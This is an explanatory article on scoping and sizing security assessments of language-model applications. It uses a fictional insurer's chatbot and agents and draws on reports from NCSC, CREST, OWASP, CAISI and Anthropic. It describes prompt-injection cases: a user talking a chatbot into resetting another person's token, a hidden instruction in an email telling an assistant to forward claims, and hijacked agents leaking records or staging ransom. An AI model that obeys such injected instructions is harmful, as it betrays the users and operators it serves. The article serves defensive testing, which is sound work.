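# Scoping an AI security assessment: what sets its depth and cost

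## What an AI security assessment is and what its scope fixes

An AI security assessment is a time-limited test in which people or programs attack an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Security firms sell it as AI penetration testing or AI red teaming, and they usually price it by the tester-day, which is eight hours of one tester's work. Before the work starts, the buyer and tester agree in writing on the scope, which sets out the parts of the system the test covers, the attackers it assumes, the accounts and methods the testers may use, and the dates. The scope determines most of the price. It also limits what a clean result means, because testers can't find weaknesses in parts of the system they didn't attack.

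Official guidance calls for such tests but gives little help in deciding how large they should be. Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers must put every model and application through a security assessment before release. They should use independent testers with skills relevant to the system, and should test again after a major update. None of these provisions specifies a number of days or attempts. The European standards body ETSI (2026) has since announced a European standard for securing AI, EN 304 223. It builds on the UK code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. For British public bodies, *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), describes a framework for choosing tests by the type of AI system, its use and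 the level of risk. Choosing security tests this way requires some knowledge of what AI systems consist of.

### The parts of an AI system and how attackers use them

The central component is a model, here a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text it receives is the prompt, such as the question "Am I covered for a burst pipe?" that a policyholder types into an insurer's chat window. The insurer puts a system prompt ahead of that question, a standing set of instructions such as "Answer questions about home insurance and give no legal advice."

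A general model lacks the insurer's current policy wording, so the insurer adds retrieval (often called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Software searches a store of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer the question about the burst pipe from the policy's clause on water damage. A tool is a function or service that the model can call, such as a database query or a password reset. The model writes a request, and ordinary software executes it. An agent is a model that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. If a customer writes that they have moved house, an agent might look up the policy, calculate the new premium and change the address without a person choosing the steps. A guardrail is a control that restricts what the model receives, outputs or does, such as a filter that blocks any answer containing a bank account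 number.

The characteristic attack on such systems is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text. *LLMs in Applications*, a scoping guide from the consultancy Include Security, describes a hypothetical support chatbot whose one tool resets a user's access token (a secret that works much like a password). Its system prompt limits users to resetting their own tokens. A user called Eve asks for a reset of Bob's token, and the chatbot refuses. She then writes that Bob has asked for the reset and asks the chatbot to help him. The model now treats the request as Bob's, resets the token and shows Eve the new one.

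In indirect prompt injection, the model reads the attacker's text inside other content, such as an email, so the attacker doesn't need an account. For example, someone emails the insurer a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward recent claims to an outside address. The assistant reads that instruction when an employee later asks it to summarise the inbox.

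*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces both forms to the fact that a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. (SQL injection is an older attack that inserts database commands through an input field.) Developers can train a model to give its real instructions priority, or mark which text is data, but these measures do not make the distinction inherent to the model. NCSC proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. If that is right, an assessment has to establish how much authority the model has as well as how easily someone can confuse it.

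Three versions of a fictional insurer's assistant illustrate the differences. Version A answers anyone's questions from public help pages. Version B adds retrieval from internal documents and three user roles (groups of users with the same permissions): customers, claims handlers and supervisors. Version C adds three specialist agents and an orchestrator, a program that passes each task to one of them. Four of its ten tools change data: they reset a password, change a postal address, change the bank account for payouts and approve a small claim. Version C also retrieves from customer emails, its third source after the help pages and internal documents, and has two guardrails, one filtering the model's input and the other its output.

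### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

The same budget can go to three kinds of work. The cheapest is usually an automated scan, in which a program checks for known weaknesses. According to *Penetration Testing*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, a scanner catalogues such weaknesses, whereas a penetration test checks whether someone can chain and exploit them to reach a meaningful objective, such as extracting sensitive data.

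A scan of a language model typically sends it a fixed set of hostile prompts and measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined 23 resources for this kind of work, of which 18 could run tests directly against a target. Some tools, such as NVIDIA's Garak, come with a ready-made set of prompts. They are convenient and handle many tests at once, but may miss weaknesses that appear only over several turns of conversation or against an attacker who adapts. Others, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, provide software for running tests and leave testers to write the attacks. In more than half of the tools, another AI model can judge whether an attack succeeded. CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable those judgments are, so a buyer should be wary of a success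 rate that no person has checked.

In a penetration test, people attack a system, often with help from scanners. One definition in *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes assessors "typically working under specific constraints" who try to defeat a system's security features. The NIST text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* lists time, resources and skills among those constraints. A penetration test therefore measures resistance to a given amount of effort by people of a given skill, and its result means little to a reader who does not know how much effort and skill were involved.

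A red-team exercise has a wider target than a penetration test. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business processes, carried out under realistic conditions to assess both the organisation and its systems. For the insurer, such an exercise would also show whether the security staff notice a run of strange emails and what they do next, which a penetration test of the assistant could leave out.

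Sellers and authors use these names loosely. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a guide to choosing "AI red teaming" providers. The German security firm usd reviewed that guide in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) and wrote that people in German-speaking markets would commonly understand the services in it as pentests (penetration tests). CSET uses "AI red-teaming" for a still broader practice, which includes checking whether a model produces violent content.

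"AI penetration test" can also mean an ordinary penetration test done with the help of AI. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security testing firms, reports that 69% of penetration testing providers already use AI. One CREST accreditation, opened in July 2026, covers how firms use AI in their own work, and a separate one, Security Testing of AI, covers firms that test AI systems. A buyer who reads "CREST-accredited for AI" in a proposal should ask which of the two the firm holds.

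### Why the test covers the whole system

Eve's attack shows why testing the model alone is a poor substitute for testing the whole system. The model misread her message, but the damage came from the account service behind it, which accepted any request from the chatbot without checking who had asked. Include Security would prefer the chatbot only to explain how to reset a token. Failing that, the reset should run on Eve's own login credential, which the model can neither read nor change. She could then reset only her own token, whatever she persuaded the model to do. Testers who had only the model could have found that it was easy to persuade, but not whether persuading it could cause any damage.

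Include Security's working rule, drawn from cases like this, is to assume that a user can reach whatever the model can reach. An attacker can also use the model's output to exploit flaws in the ordinary code around it. If a web page displays an answer without proper encoding, the attacker may get the model to write a script that runs in the reader's browser. If a program copies the output into a command line, the attacker may gain control of the machine.

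CREST built its Security Testing of AI standard, launched in August 2026, on this view. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that the test extends to applications, prompts and system instructions, retrieval mechanisms, data sources, memory, tools, plugins, interfaces to other software, orchestration layers and any downstream system that the AI's output affects. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* calls this the full stack through which a real attack would move. CREST assesses firms on their expertise, methods, governance, quality controls and the evidence behind their conclusions. Firms must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

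The accreditation applies to the firm, so the buyer of a particular test still has to write its scope. usd faults the OWASP guide for looking at AI red teaming in isolation from the web front ends, apps and permissions around the model. Both usd and CREST's members sell tests and can charge more when the scope is wider, but the token example holds regardless of that interest. The British Standards Institution also chose the wider scope, in its case to measure how well language-model applications perform. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the assessment focuses on the finished application, to capture the effects of an organisation's own data, prompts, retrieval and guardrails.

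### What buyer and tester agree

Even when the whole system is the object of the assessment, some parts may get less effort than others, or none. For Include Security, scoping is mainly a matter of deciding which components the assessment must include and how much time it needs. If the testers have too much time, the organisation pays for hours that turn up less and less after the sensible test cases are covered. If they have too little, they skip cases or leave the organisation with less assurance than it requires. Include Security estimates the time by looking first at what the model can access. A chatbot that can read only public documents takes fewer hours to test meaningfully than one that can change accounts.

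A written scope breaks those two questions into several more. The right-hand column gives examples for version C of the insurer's assistant.

| Item | What the parties settle | Example for version C |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Which parts testers may attack, and which they must leave alone | Chat window, orchestrator and agents, ten tools, three retrieval sources, both filters; the bank's own systems stay out |
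| Attackers assumed | Who attacks, and what they control at the start | A dishonest customer; a stranger who can send an email |
| Accounts | Which logins testers receive | Two customers, one claims handler, one supervisor |
| Access | What testers may see beyond a user's view | System prompts, list of tools, architecture diagram |
| Environment | The live service or a copy | A copy filled with invented customers |
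| Methods | Which techniques are allowed, and when testing must stop | Manual attacks and automated prompts; stop if a message leaves the copy |
| Time | Dates and number of tester-days | A fixed number of days within one month |

Small entries in the scope can decide whether a test is possible. To show safely that one customer can read another's claims, a tester needs two customer accounts, so that the tester controls both. AppSec Labs, a security firm, lists prerequisites for one of its tests that include an ordinary account, the architecture from the operator, and a non-production environment with its own account at the model provider. The access entry can range from black-box testing, where testers see only what an outsider sees, to white-box testing, where they also get designs and code.

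The components entry in a scope covers more unstated work than any other. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a blog post by the practitioner devansh, separates four layers: the model, the data pipeline with its retrieval, the integrations, and the underlying infrastructure. The agent assessment that the firm SRLabs describes in *AI security* begins with exposed internal endpoints, credentials and administration pages. It then examines whether the system checks permission for every action the agent can call, what the tools can reach on the network, and whether one agent can read what another wrote. If a scope names only "the chatbot", the client and the assessor could disagree about whether it includes any of this work.

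Limits on methods protect the buyer. Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026) reports on a CREST survey of 26 firms that carry out threat-led penetration tests, which imitate particular real attackers. The study examined these tests mainly in financial services. Of the firms surveyed, 68% put scope and operational control among the top three delivery risks. The sample is small and the firms were answering about their own use of AI in testing, but the same precautions apply to an AI security assessment: network restrictions, access permissions, monitoring, stop conditions and client approvals. In the survey, 92% thought a tester needs the client's explicit consent before sending client information to an external AI service, and 62% thought the same of letting an AI act autonomously in a test. Waiting for human approval makes a simulated attack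 slower than a real one, which can distort the picture of how well the organisation detects and responds to attacks. CREST recommends recording the change and considering its effect on the conclusions.

### How a threat model bounds the test

The row on assumed attackers determines most of the other rows. A threat model describes who might attack, what they control and what they want. Testers use it to derive attack paths, which are routes from something an attacker controls to a harm. CSET compares choosing a threat model to hiring a team to break into a bank's vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the door, it gives the team personnel files instead, because lockpicks would only make them look suspicious. If the bank tests against the wrong kind of attacker and the vault stays shut, the bank gets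 a false sense of security.

CSET describes two threat models from real exercises on language models. In the first, a company's assistant can read, write and send emails and has access to private company data. Attackers who know something about the system plant hidden instructions that make the assistant send them that data, and the company's finances or plans become public. In the second, a general chatbot with some knowledge of law gives false legal advice to ordinary users with no legal training, who act on it and may face fines or court sanctions.

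The threat model limits what testers may try and defines what counts as a failure. A wrong statement about contract law is a finding only in the second exercise. That exercise has no attacker, so buyers would not normally consider it a security assessment, though a firm could sell either exercise as red teaming. Even for a single system, one test cannot replace another. CSET notes that a tool that tricks the email assistant into leaking data does not fully represent the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure by itself while serving a well-meaning user.

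Version A of the insurer's assistant has a short list of attack paths. An anonymous visitor controls only what they type, and the documents behind the assistant are already public, so the remaining attacks mostly misuse the output, for example by getting a script into another reader's browser. The list is short because of what version A can access. usd objects to OWASP's division into simple and advanced systems for this reason, since a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger operations. In version B, a customer may try to get a document that only claims handlers should see. In version C, an attack can start outside the insurer. A stranger's email enters through retrieval, an agent follows the instruction in it, and a tool changes the bank account for someone's payout. Testers won't try this attack if the scope assumes that the only attacker is a dishonest customer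 using the chat window.

A threat model also goes out of date. Under the UK government's code, developers and operators must address the risks that arise whenever they introduce or update a setting or configuration option. If the insurer switches on email retrieval a month after a test of version B, the stranger's email becomes an attack path that the test did not cover.

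## How many attempts it takes to find a weakness

In Include Security's example, Eve got Bob's reset token with her second message, but someone else who sent the same two messages might have got two refusals. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same input can produce different responses.

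In ordinary software, a request that fails once will normally keep failing until someone changes something, so a tester can often try it just once. With a model, one refusal rules out very little, because even an attack that works half the time will fail on the first try as often as it succeeds. One success proves that the attack path exists but shows little about how often the attack works, since an attack that works 5% of the time will still succeed on the first try in one test out of twenty. *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, therefore tells testers to run each test several times and report how often an attack reproduces instead of a single pass or fail. The number of runs needed depends on how rare a success the buyer wants the test to catch.

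### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that no attempt influences another. One attempt fails with probability 1 - p. All of n attempts fail with probability (1 - p) multiplied by itself n times, which is (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 - (1 - p)^n

An attack that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts (1 - 0.98^10) and an 87% chance in 100. If p is the success rate per attempt, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 - p)^n. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success means bringing that down to 0.05, which takes n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 - p) attempts. At 2%, this rounds up to 149.

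| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

Suppose the stranger's email makes version C of the insurer's assistant change someone's payout account 2% of the time. A tester who sends it ten times will miss the weakness in more than four cases out of five, despite having thought of the right attack.

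These numbers apply only if each attempt is a complete run of the attack path. For the email, the message has to arrive, the assistant has to retrieve it, and the tool has to be allowed to act. After a success, someone has to change the bank account back before the next attempt. OWASP AI Exchange also says testers should use the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that are in production, and send attacks through the system's own interface so that they pass through its filters. Sending the email's text straight to the model 149 times would not measure how often the complete attack succeeds.

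Testers also have to judge each attempt correctly, and when attacks rarely succeed, even a small error rate matters. If an automated judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of attempts, 200 attempts against a perfectly safe system will produce about two false findings. When an attack is meant to change something (here, the account number in the customer's record), the judge can check for that change, which is usually more reliable than reading the model's answer.

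### What a clean result rules out

Testers often find nothing, but the number of failed attempts still gives an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 - p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p, so the equation (1 - p)^n = 0.05 reduces to n × p = -ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The upper bound after n failed attempts is therefore about 3/n.

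Sixty clean attempts are thus consistent with a success rate of up to about 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.5% takes 600 clean attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. The 3/n approximation is loose for very short runs. For ten clean attempts it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%, so an attack that works a quarter of the time could go undetected in a test of that length.

The bound applies only to the set of attempts the tester repeated. Suppose a tester makes 600 attempts on version C, spread evenly over 30 attack paths, and all of them fail. The report could truthfully put the average success rate below 0.5%. But each path had only 20 attempts, so the rate on any one of them could be as high as 14%. If one path had a rate of 13% and the other 29 had a rate of zero, the average would be about 0.4%, which is within the reported bound. If that one path changes payout accounts,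 an insurer who saw only the average would miss what it most needed to know. A scope that fixes the total number of attempts should therefore also set a minimum for each path that could do serious harm.

### Whether the attacker can retry

How low the rate has to be depends on how many tries a real attacker gets. usd AG's *Pentest of AI/LLM Systems* (2026) distinguishes two measures on this basis. The attack success rate matters most when a weakness lets an attacker target other users, because the attack has to work when the victim encounters it. The second measure, pass@k, is the probability that an attack succeeds at least once in k attempts. It matters when the attacker can keep trying, for example by using the model's output to break into a system behind it. If the attempts are independent, pass@k is the detection formula with k in place of n.

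A dishonest customer in the insurer's chat window can start a new conversation after every refusal, so the relevant figure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here k depends on how soon someone would notice. An attacker who hides a script in a single claims document that one particular claims handler will open once gets only one attempt. An attack with a 2% success rate is a serious problem in the first case and a much smaller one in the second.

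usd AG goes further and holds that an attack on other users must succeed with near-absolute certainty. That seems too strict when there are many victims. An attacker who puts the same text in front of 1,000 readers' assistants, at a success rate of 0.2% each, has an 86% chance of catching at least one of them and can expect to catch two. Each victim meets the attack only once, yet the attacker has had a thousand tries. If the attacker doesn't care who the victim is, pass@k is the better measure here too.

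The two calculations combine into a rough rule for sizing a test. Say the insurer wants a customer who can try ten times unnoticed to have at most a 5% chance of success. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.5%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes 600 clean attempts on that one path. An attacker with 100 tries raises the number to 6,000, so the tester needs about 60 clean attempts for every try the attacker gets. A program can make thousands of attempts on a chat window, at a cost that depends on the system, but few testers will run 6,000 complete email attacks by hand. For the email path, the insurer may do better to limit the number of tries, or to move the permission check out of the model's reach as in the token example, and then have the testers attack the limit or the check.

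### Success rates after repeated attempts

In tests on real models, repeated attempts raise the success rate, though less than the formula predicts. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave an early public demonstration in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich. While doing an ordinary task for a user, the agent came across data containing an attack that told it to do something else. The testers chose five hostile tasks, from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address up to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25.

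That model is long out of date, and newer ones resist such attacks far better, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chances several times over. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

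Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often indirect prompt injections succeeded on a Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a competition, chosen because they tended to work on several models. The competition had 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and tool use, and an attack succeeded if it caused irreversible harm, such as leaked private data or an unintended payment. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rate rose from 0.5% to 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, and from 3.1% to 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

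Comparisons between companies need some care because Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own models without extra safeguards and on its rivals' public services, which may have had some. That difference doesn't affect the rise from one attempt to fifteen within each model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model does about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card.

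A buyer may not find such figures for the model its system uses. In a comparison of four developers' safety documents, the technology news site VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google and Meta published no multi-attempt results. Even when a developer publishes a curve, the insurer's prompts, tools and documents differ from the benchmark's. The insurer can use the curve to estimate how many attempts to plan for, but it still needs to test its own system.

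### Why the formula overstates the effect of repetition

The table compares several of these results with what the formula gives if every attempt has the average chance of success. It also includes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen.

| Test | One attempt | After repetition | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hostile tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
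| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The prediction is too high in every row, most likely because the average mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose one attack path works 4% of the time and another never works. The average is 2%, which the formula turns into an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But 100 attempts will almost always produce a success on the first path and never on the second, so the actual chance for a path picked at random is 49%.

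Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 include a test in which all the successful attacks came from a single scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model, using extended thinking, operated a computer. It succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. The success rate was about 7.5% in that one scenario and zero in the other 13. In a larger test on coding, the same kind of attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and broke 13 of 40 scenarios. If each attempt had independently had a 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 27.

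So a tester who plans 149 attempts per path because the average success rate is 2% shouldn't expect to find 95% of the weaknesses. On a path that works one time in a thousand, 149 attempts have only a 14% chance of succeeding even once. It makes more sense to give every path a first round of attempts, then give more to those where a success would do the most damage. Among CAISI's five tasks, for example, file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against neglecting it because its consequences are much worse than those of a stray email.

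Attempts within one conversation depend on each other more directly. A refusal stays in the text the model reads next and may make another refusal more likely, or the attacker may use it to find a better approach. Testers who want to use the formula should start each attempt in a fresh conversation and count a long conversation as one attempt.

### When a better attack is worth more than repeats

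These calculations assume the attacker keeps using the same attack, but real attackers change theirs when it fails. In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack already in AgentDojo hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which they weren't designed for. By the formula, it would take 15 independent attempts with the old attack to match one attempt with the best new one, and no number would be enough on a path where the old attack never works.

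Success rates can also rise within a single conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker rephrased, split up or escalated a request. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that rise comes from repetition, since the conversations averaged nearly five messages. With five independent tries, at least one would succeed about 13% of the time against GPT-5.4 and about 17% against Opus 4.6. This rough estimate suggests that adapting helped the attacker considerably against GPT-5.4 but not against Opus 4.6. Against three of Amazon's models, conversations worked less well than single messages. A test of version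 C should include both methods, because the results of one don't reliably predict the results of the other.

Anthropic, like CSET, warns against relying on a fixed set of attacks. Its automated attacker learns from the results of its attempts, but for the coding test it had trained on earlier models before attacking Opus 5. An attacker trained directly on Opus 5 might exceed its 0.56% success rate. But Anthropic also points out that the attacker could practise on the test scenarios themselves and make up to 200 attempts at each. A criminal usually can't see the target system in advance, and every failed attempt risks detection.

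The 3/n bound can be low simply because the attacks were weak. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of a coding agent in which 72 scenarios, run ten times each, produced no successful attacks. A researcher's targeted attack then worked about 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. If the 720 runs are treated as independent attempts, the clean result puts the success rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those the testers had used. Ten thousand automated attempts may well reveal fewer weaknesses than 500 attempts and three days of a skilled tester's time, so a buyer comparing two proposals should ask how the testers will develop new attacks once the first ones fail.

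### When to stop looking for new weaknesses

Once an attack has worked, testers need to repeat it only to measure how often it succeeds. It is harder to decide when to stop searching for unknown weaknesses, because testers can't count what they haven't found. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows an answer from ecology for fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software. Each input is like a trapped animal, and a new kind of behaviour is like a new species. An ecologist who keeps catching the same few species has probably seen most of what the traps can catch, but if many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

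The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new is the number of findings seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts. If any given past attempt had come last, it would have revealed something new only if its finding appeared in no other attempt. The share of past attempts that meet this condition therefore estimates the chance for the next one. If a tester has made 200 attempts and four findings have appeared exactly once, the estimate is 4/200, or 2%. Another 50 attempts of the same kind should yield at most about one new finding, because the chance falls as the search goes on.

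The buyer and tester can turn this into a stopping rule by agreeing on a threshold in the scope, say 0.5%. Suppose the next 200 attempts reproduce three of the four single findings and produce one new finding. Two findings have now appeared exactly once in 400 attempts, so the estimate is 0.5% and the tester can stop using that method. If new single findings kept appearing, the estimate would stay high and the tester would have a reason to ask for more time. With so few findings, the estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be half or twice the estimate.

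The parties also have to agree on what counts as a different finding. If every new wording of the same attack counts, nearly all findings will occur only once and the testing will never meet the rule for stopping. For version C, a sensible unit might be each combination of entry point and harm, so that ten differently worded emails that all change a payout account count as one finding.

When a test has found no weaknesses, there are no single findings and the estimate is zero, but weaknesses may still exist. Testers can instead count every kind of behaviour, harmless or not. For an agent, each distinct sequence of tool calls could count as one behaviour. If the categories are fine enough, a weakness that nobody has seen yet would appear as a new behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a new weakness. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimate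 this way for test campaigns that have exposed no errors.

The rule suits automated attacks better than human ones because it assumes that the next attempt comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If a person types 200 messages into the chat window and then starts sending emails, the old estimate doesn't apply to the emails, so each method needs its own count. The estimate also doesn't account for harm. OWASP AI Exchange advises against dismissing an outcome with severe consequences merely because it is rare, so a path that ends in a changed bank account should get its agreed minimum of attempts even when the estimate for the whole test has fallen below the threshold.

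## Tools and the number of agents

Agreeing on a minimum number of attempts for each attack path only helps if the buyer and tester know which paths exist. To find them, they can start from Include Security's assumption that a user can reach anything the model can reach, as Eve reached the account service through the chatbot.

A test may later show that the assumption is wrong for a particular tool, for example because the service behind the tool checks Eve's own login. Until then, the assumption gives both parties a list to work from. For a support chatbot, Include Security asks which requests the chatbot can help with, whether it only repeats documentation and whether it can change anything. For a tool that drafts text, the company asks which users' data the tool draws on, whether that data mixes with other people's, and where the finished text ends up.

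### Why access to tools is the better measure

An insurer's model and the length of its system prompt are poor guides to the size of the test, though they are easier to give when asking for a quotation. Suppose the two attackers in version C's scope, the dishonest customer and the stranger with an email, might each reach all ten tools. There are then 20 combinations of entry point and tool. A full test makes 149 attempts on each, enough for a 95% chance of catching an attack that works 2% of the time, for a total of 2,980. An eleventh tool would add 298 attempts, while doubling the length of the system prompt would add none unless it introduced a new source or action.

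Few insurers would pay for 2,980 complete runs, but they can use the count to see what they could cut from the test. A more resistant model would not change the count.

A public competition on agents with tools gives this view some support. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited people to attack agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Almost 2,000 people took part over a month in March and April 2025, for $171,800 in prizes. Each scenario fixed the agent's instructions, its simulated tools and the harm that counted as a success. An AI judge assessed the entries first, and human experts were available for appeals.

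The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The paper's average of 12.7% is successes divided by user sessions, not attempts. The participants made every model commit every kind of violation the organisers had set as a target.

In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up the records of any of 100 patients by user number. Its system prompt contained rules against looking up anyone except the current user and against disclosing another patient's records. The paper shows a conversation in which an attacker got the agent to break both rules. The rules may have made the attack harder, but the agent could still access every patient's records.

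A model's size and capability were poor predictors of how well it resisted attacks. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. More capable models tended to resist somewhat better, but there were too many exceptions to base a test plan on this trend.

The organisers also collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attempt per target broke 20% to 60% of targets, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them on most models. These attacks had already worked somewhere, so the figures apply to an attacker who has a good library of attacks. Testers can build such a library too, and it is a cheap way to start a test because attacks that beat a resistant model often beat weaker ones.

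All of these models are now old. Anthropic's 2026 figures are much lower and differ widely between models, so the choice of model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. The tools, not the model, determine what a successful attack can do. The competition supports this only indirectly, because its main results compare models and types of attack and don't separate agents with many tools from agents with few.

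### What testers examine for each tool

Testers can start with the tools listed in the buyer's documents, but they should compare that list with what the running system can call, including tools left over from earlier releases. For each tool, they need to know who may call it, with whose credentials and which parameters, whether it changes data, whether anyone can undo the change, and where its output goes next.

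The tool's credentials determine whether the service behind it can distinguish between callers. If version C changes bank accounts through one shared service login, the account system cannot tell whether a request came from the customer, a claims handler or an attacker. If the tool uses the customer's own login, the account system can reject a request that concerns someone else.

OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to check access control without the model, by sending crafted requests directly to the layer that enforces it. That layer is ordinary software, so one refusal is usually enough to show that a case is blocked, and a few dozen requests may replace hundreds of conversations with the model. If the only rule against changing other customers' accounts is a sentence in the system prompt, the crafted request will succeed, and the testers will have a serious finding on the first day.

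A working login check stops a dishonest customer from changing another customer's bank account, but it doesn't stop every attack. If a customer is logged in when the assistant reads a stranger's email, the model may follow an instruction in the email to change that customer's account. The request would pass the check because it carries a valid login for that account. For cases like this, Include Security recommends that the user confirm the action in a prompt outside the model. Testers still have to try this attack on the complete system, repeating it as many times as its consequences justify.

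Parameters matter because an attacker who controls the model can choose any value the model can set. In Include Security's safe version of the token reset, the model supplies only the name of the action, so the attacker has almost nothing to vary. A payout tool that lets the model fill in both the customer number and the new account number lets the attacker target any customer.

An inventory for version C might look like this if the insurer has not yet moved any parameters out of the model's control.

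| Tool | What the model can set | Can the insurer undo it? | What it affects next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | Customer number | Yes, but the attacker may already have read the account | Whoever receives the new password |
| Change a postal address | Customer number, address | Yes, apart from letters already sent | All later post |
| Change the payout account | Customer number, account number | Easily only until the next payout | The payment system |
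| Approve a small claim | Claim number, amount | Easily only until the money leaves | The payment system |
| Six tools that only read | Customer or claim number | No, once an outsider has seen the record | The chat answer, or another agent |

The last row is easy to underrate because an insurer can restore an old address but can't undo the disclosure of a medical report to a stranger. Across the Gray Swan competition, attempts to extract confidential information succeeded in 17.1% of sessions, compared with 15.9% for attempts to trigger forbidden actions.

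Tools can also be more dangerous together than apart. If the insurer sends new passwords by post, an attacker can change the address and then reset the password. Ten tools make 90 ordered pairs (10 × 9), too many to test one by one. Testers can narrow them down to the pairs in which one tool changes something the other relies on, such as the address.

Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an assessment of a client's healthcare app, in which a chatbot asks the user questions and then writes a brochure of health insurance guidance. The app combines the user's insurance coverage with public health information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to external tools and data. Kroll warns that developers using MCP have to add authentication and authorisation themselves and often make mistakes when they do.

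Kroll found that the chatbot went beyond the guidance it was supposed to give. More seriously, the testers could get it to produce a brochure containing malicious code, which an attacker might use to steal any health data the app could access. Nothing in Kroll's description suggests that the app could change a record or make a payment, so if the client had sized the test by counting tools that change data, it could have left out the brochure. Kroll sells these assessments, and it doesn't say how many days or attempts this one took.

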